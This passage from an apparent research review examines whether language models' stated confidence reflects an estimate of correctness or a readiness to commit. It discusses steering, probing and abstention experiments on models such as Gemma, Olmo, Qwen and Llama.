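The remainder could therefore reflect either readiness to commit or error in an estimate of correctness. The difference matters for the content claim because a state can represent something inaccurately. A thermostat mounted above a radiator switches the heating according to its own reading, so that reading may predict the heating much better than it predicts the temperature of the room. We would still say that the thermostat measures temperature, but badly. Changing the stakes before the model answers would help to separate the two interpretations. Telling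 the model in the prompt that a wrong answer would have serious consequences should reduce readiness to commit but not change an estimate of correctness.

### How good a stand-in log-probability is

The residual analysis also depends on how well log-probability captures the evidence. In the models without reasoning, log-probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the ratings. When Kumaran used both to predict correctness, the ratings added very little. So on multiple-choice questions, log-probability seems to capture most of the information about correctness that the ratings contain, even where it is a weak predictor itself. It is less certain that log-probability captures what the model treats as evidence, because a misleading clue could raise the model's estimate without affecting a measure that we validate against the right answers.

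Log-probability is a poor measure of evidence in reasoning models. Such a model has usually chosen an answer in its reasoning before it writes one, so the chosen option has a probability close to 1. Kumaran often had to cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and ask for an answer there. The ratings predicted correctness better than log-probability did in four of the seven combinations where he had both measures. After he removed log-probability and actual correctness from the ratings, they typically kept about 87% of their power to predict abstention, but removing a weak measure of evidence would leave most of the evidence in place. The raw gap extends well to reasoning models, with a median of +0.16, but the argument that something other than evidence produces the gap does not extend well to them.

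### What the state after the answer contains

Probes of internal activity immediately after the answer predicted the later decision much better than they predicted correctness, both in Gemma 4 (0.94 against 0.66) and in Gemma 3 (0.95 against 0.64). The decision and correctness probes used directions nearly at right angles to each other. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the decision probe reached only 0.68 in Gemma 4, so most of the signal arises later.

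This contrast is evidence about what information the state carries, but it has a simple explanation. A model's decision whether to abstain depends on its own processing, which researchers can record, while the correctness of its answer also depends on facts the model may not have. If it has learned the wrong date for a battle, we shouldn't expect a probe to find the error. So we should expect the decision to be easier to decode than correctness, even if the state is the model's best estimate of correctness.

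The shape of the signal slightly favours readiness to commit over an estimate of probability. Activity along the decision direction in Gemma 4 formed two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. An estimate of probability should vary more smoothly, although some of the separation must come from training the probe to distinguish answering from abstaining.

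Kumaran then steered Gemma 4's decision to abstain, using one direction built from high and low ratings and another built from high and low log-probabilities. He first removed from each direction the part that lay along the other. Pushing the model towards low confidence along the rating direction made it abstain more. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it seldom abstained to begin with. Steering along the log-probability direction also changed how often the model abstained, so neither direction alone controls abstention.

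The experiment supports the claim that the internal state influences the decision. It does not test what the ratings are based on, because Kumaran did not measure whether steering changed them. He also took the directions from the position after the answer but applied them at the end of the decision prompt, where the model chooses between the letters A and B. A direction that favoured one of the letters would have had the same effect. Swapping the letters would check for this, as Jang and colleagues did.

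### Steering the decision to answer

Kumaran and colleagues found a much larger effect in an earlier abstention study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave Gemma 3 multiple-choice questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, even though it went from answering about a third of the questions to almost all of them.

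They attribute about 67% of the effect to a redistribution of confidence from the fifth option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The first figure is less informative than it sounds, because Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so moving probability away from the fifth option is nearly the same as abstaining less. They also built the steering direction from questions where the best answer was either far ahead of the fifth option or only slightly ahead, so the direction will include some general reluctance to abstain as well as any confidence in the answer.

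In all four models, stated confidence predicted abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for log-probability, although it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than log-probability did. They regard this as consistent with a partly separate second-order evaluation, but not as proof of one. They also told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Both the threshold and the confidence measured beforehand affected its decisions. For answers with a calibrated probability of 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 46%. A model can evidently use both a confidence estimate and a threshold to decide whether to answer, so its confidence need not be just a restatement of that decision.

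If stated confidence were simply a readout of commitment, steering a model towards commitment should raise its ratings. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Reasoning models often propose an answer, write "Wait" or "But", and check it again. In 84 to 89% of their reasoning traces, these three models proposed the same answer about five to nine times and never proposed a different one.

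After each proposal, the researchers asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 9, and they built a confidence direction from high and low ratings. They built a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and those followed by more reasoning. The table shows how steering along each direction changes the probability that the next word begins a recheck, and how it changes the rating. In each pair, the first value is the effect of steering down and the second is the effect of steering up.

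| Model | Direction | Probability of rechecking | Rating (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | +0.36 / −0.22 | −3.50 / +1.22 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | +0.26 / −0.30 | −0.47 / +0.61 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | +0.42 / −0.22 | −3.28 / +1.00 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | +0.40 / −0.24 | −0.63 / +0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | Confidence | +0.40 / −0.34 | −5.20 / +0.89 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | Commitment | +0.43 / −0.38 | −0.29 / +0.27 |

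The confidence and commitment directions change rechecking by about the same amount. The commitment direction barely lowers the ratings. It raises them 31 to 59% as much as the confidence direction does, but many ratings were already near 9, which limits how far either direction could raise them.

The confidence direction was derived from ratings, so its effect on ratings alone would prove little. Its effect on rechecking is stronger evidence, because a preference for large digits would not stop a model from writing "Wait". This suggests that the direction carries something more general than a number, which is modest evidence about what the state represents. The asymmetry is evidence against treating stated confidence and commitment as a single quantity.

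It does not refute Kumaran, though, because commitment here means ending the reasoning, and a model can do that without being sure. In some traces, Cheng and colleagues saw the model resign itself to an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem. The commitment direction also seems to act partly on words. In Olmo 3 it favoured the marker that closes the reasoning and opposed words such as "However". Such a direction could have no effect on confidence even if a deeper state of readiness did.

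Without steering, the ratings correlated only weakly with commitment (0.15). Activity along the confidence direction correlated with commitment at 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen 3, but not at all in the DeepSeek model. Cheng and colleagues accept that their steering results do not guarantee that models naturally use the direction this way. The results establish influence, but not what the ratings or the rechecking are based on.

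### Errors that a report leaves out

A model may also carry information relevant to its confidence that never reaches its report. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 to it or multiplying it by 10. A probe could tell the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models. The AUROC was still above 0.91 on kinds of error left out of the probe's training.

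The models' written answers showed almost no sign of this. The four models that did not reason at length never hedged on any of the 258 problems each was given. When the researchers asked for confidence scores, the models mostly used the two ends of the scale, and answers with the lowest scores were wrong about as often as answers with the highest.

However, "knowing" may be too strong a word for what the probe found. The same probe could not predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. The models' activity indicated that something earlier in the problem was wrong, which is different from indicating that their own answer was wrong. When Goel and colleagues had the model regenerate the altered step, the probe detected an error much less often, but the answers did not improve to match.

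They claim only that the information is decodable, and their results do not show what the reports are based on. But the results are evidence against the hypothesis that a confidence report summarises everything in the model that bears on whether the answer is right. A report could be based on one internal state and fail to reflect signs in another that the answer is wrong.

### What raises a rating

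*Wired for Overconfidence*, by Zhao and colleagues, traces a circuit that illustrates the opposite problem, in which a state raises confidence in wrong answers. They measured how strongly a model favoured ratings of 70 to 99 over ratings of 0 to 30. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components reduced this preference by 74 to 79%, which is strong evidence of influence. Their replacements resemble swaps, but showing that a report is based on a state at the final position is not very informative. They also note that their measure tracks the confidence a model expresses, not its underlying uncertainty.

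A report can become better calibrated without coming to represent correctness. A model that gave every answer the same rating, equal to its overall accuracy, would have no calibration error. In their attempts to correct the ratings, steering reduced Llama's calibration error on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.063, and a slightly stronger push reduced it to 0.020. But the stronger push worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome, from 0.146 to 0.161. This suggests that the ratings matched average accuracy better but separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

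*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found this pattern in small Qwen models. After calibration, the models' confidence ratings had about half the calibration error of a measure based on agreement among ten sampled answers, but were only half as good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

They also asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a decision to answer or pass. If all three drew on one stable estimate, they should rank the answers similarly. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and phrases, 0.25 between phrases and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.60 in advance. One reason for the low correlations is that 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or above, which left little variation to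 correlate.

But the high ratings also conflicted with the models' decisions about whether to answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass earned nothing. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive whenever p is above two-thirds. A model that was really 90% sure should therefore always answer, but these models passed 26.8% of the time when they gave a rating of at least 90.

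This matters for both the basis and the content of a report. In these models, at least, the number and the decision can't both accurately reflect the same estimate. It also limits how far Kumaran's conclusion extends, because the numerical ratings tracked readiness to commit no better than they tracked anything else. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Kumaran's figures suggest that they are, but only up to a point. The correlation between a model's phrases and its numbers ranged from 0.36 to 0.51 on short factual questions and from 0.03 to 0.46 on harder ones. An experiment that identifies the state behind one kind of rating may therefore reveal little about the state behind another.
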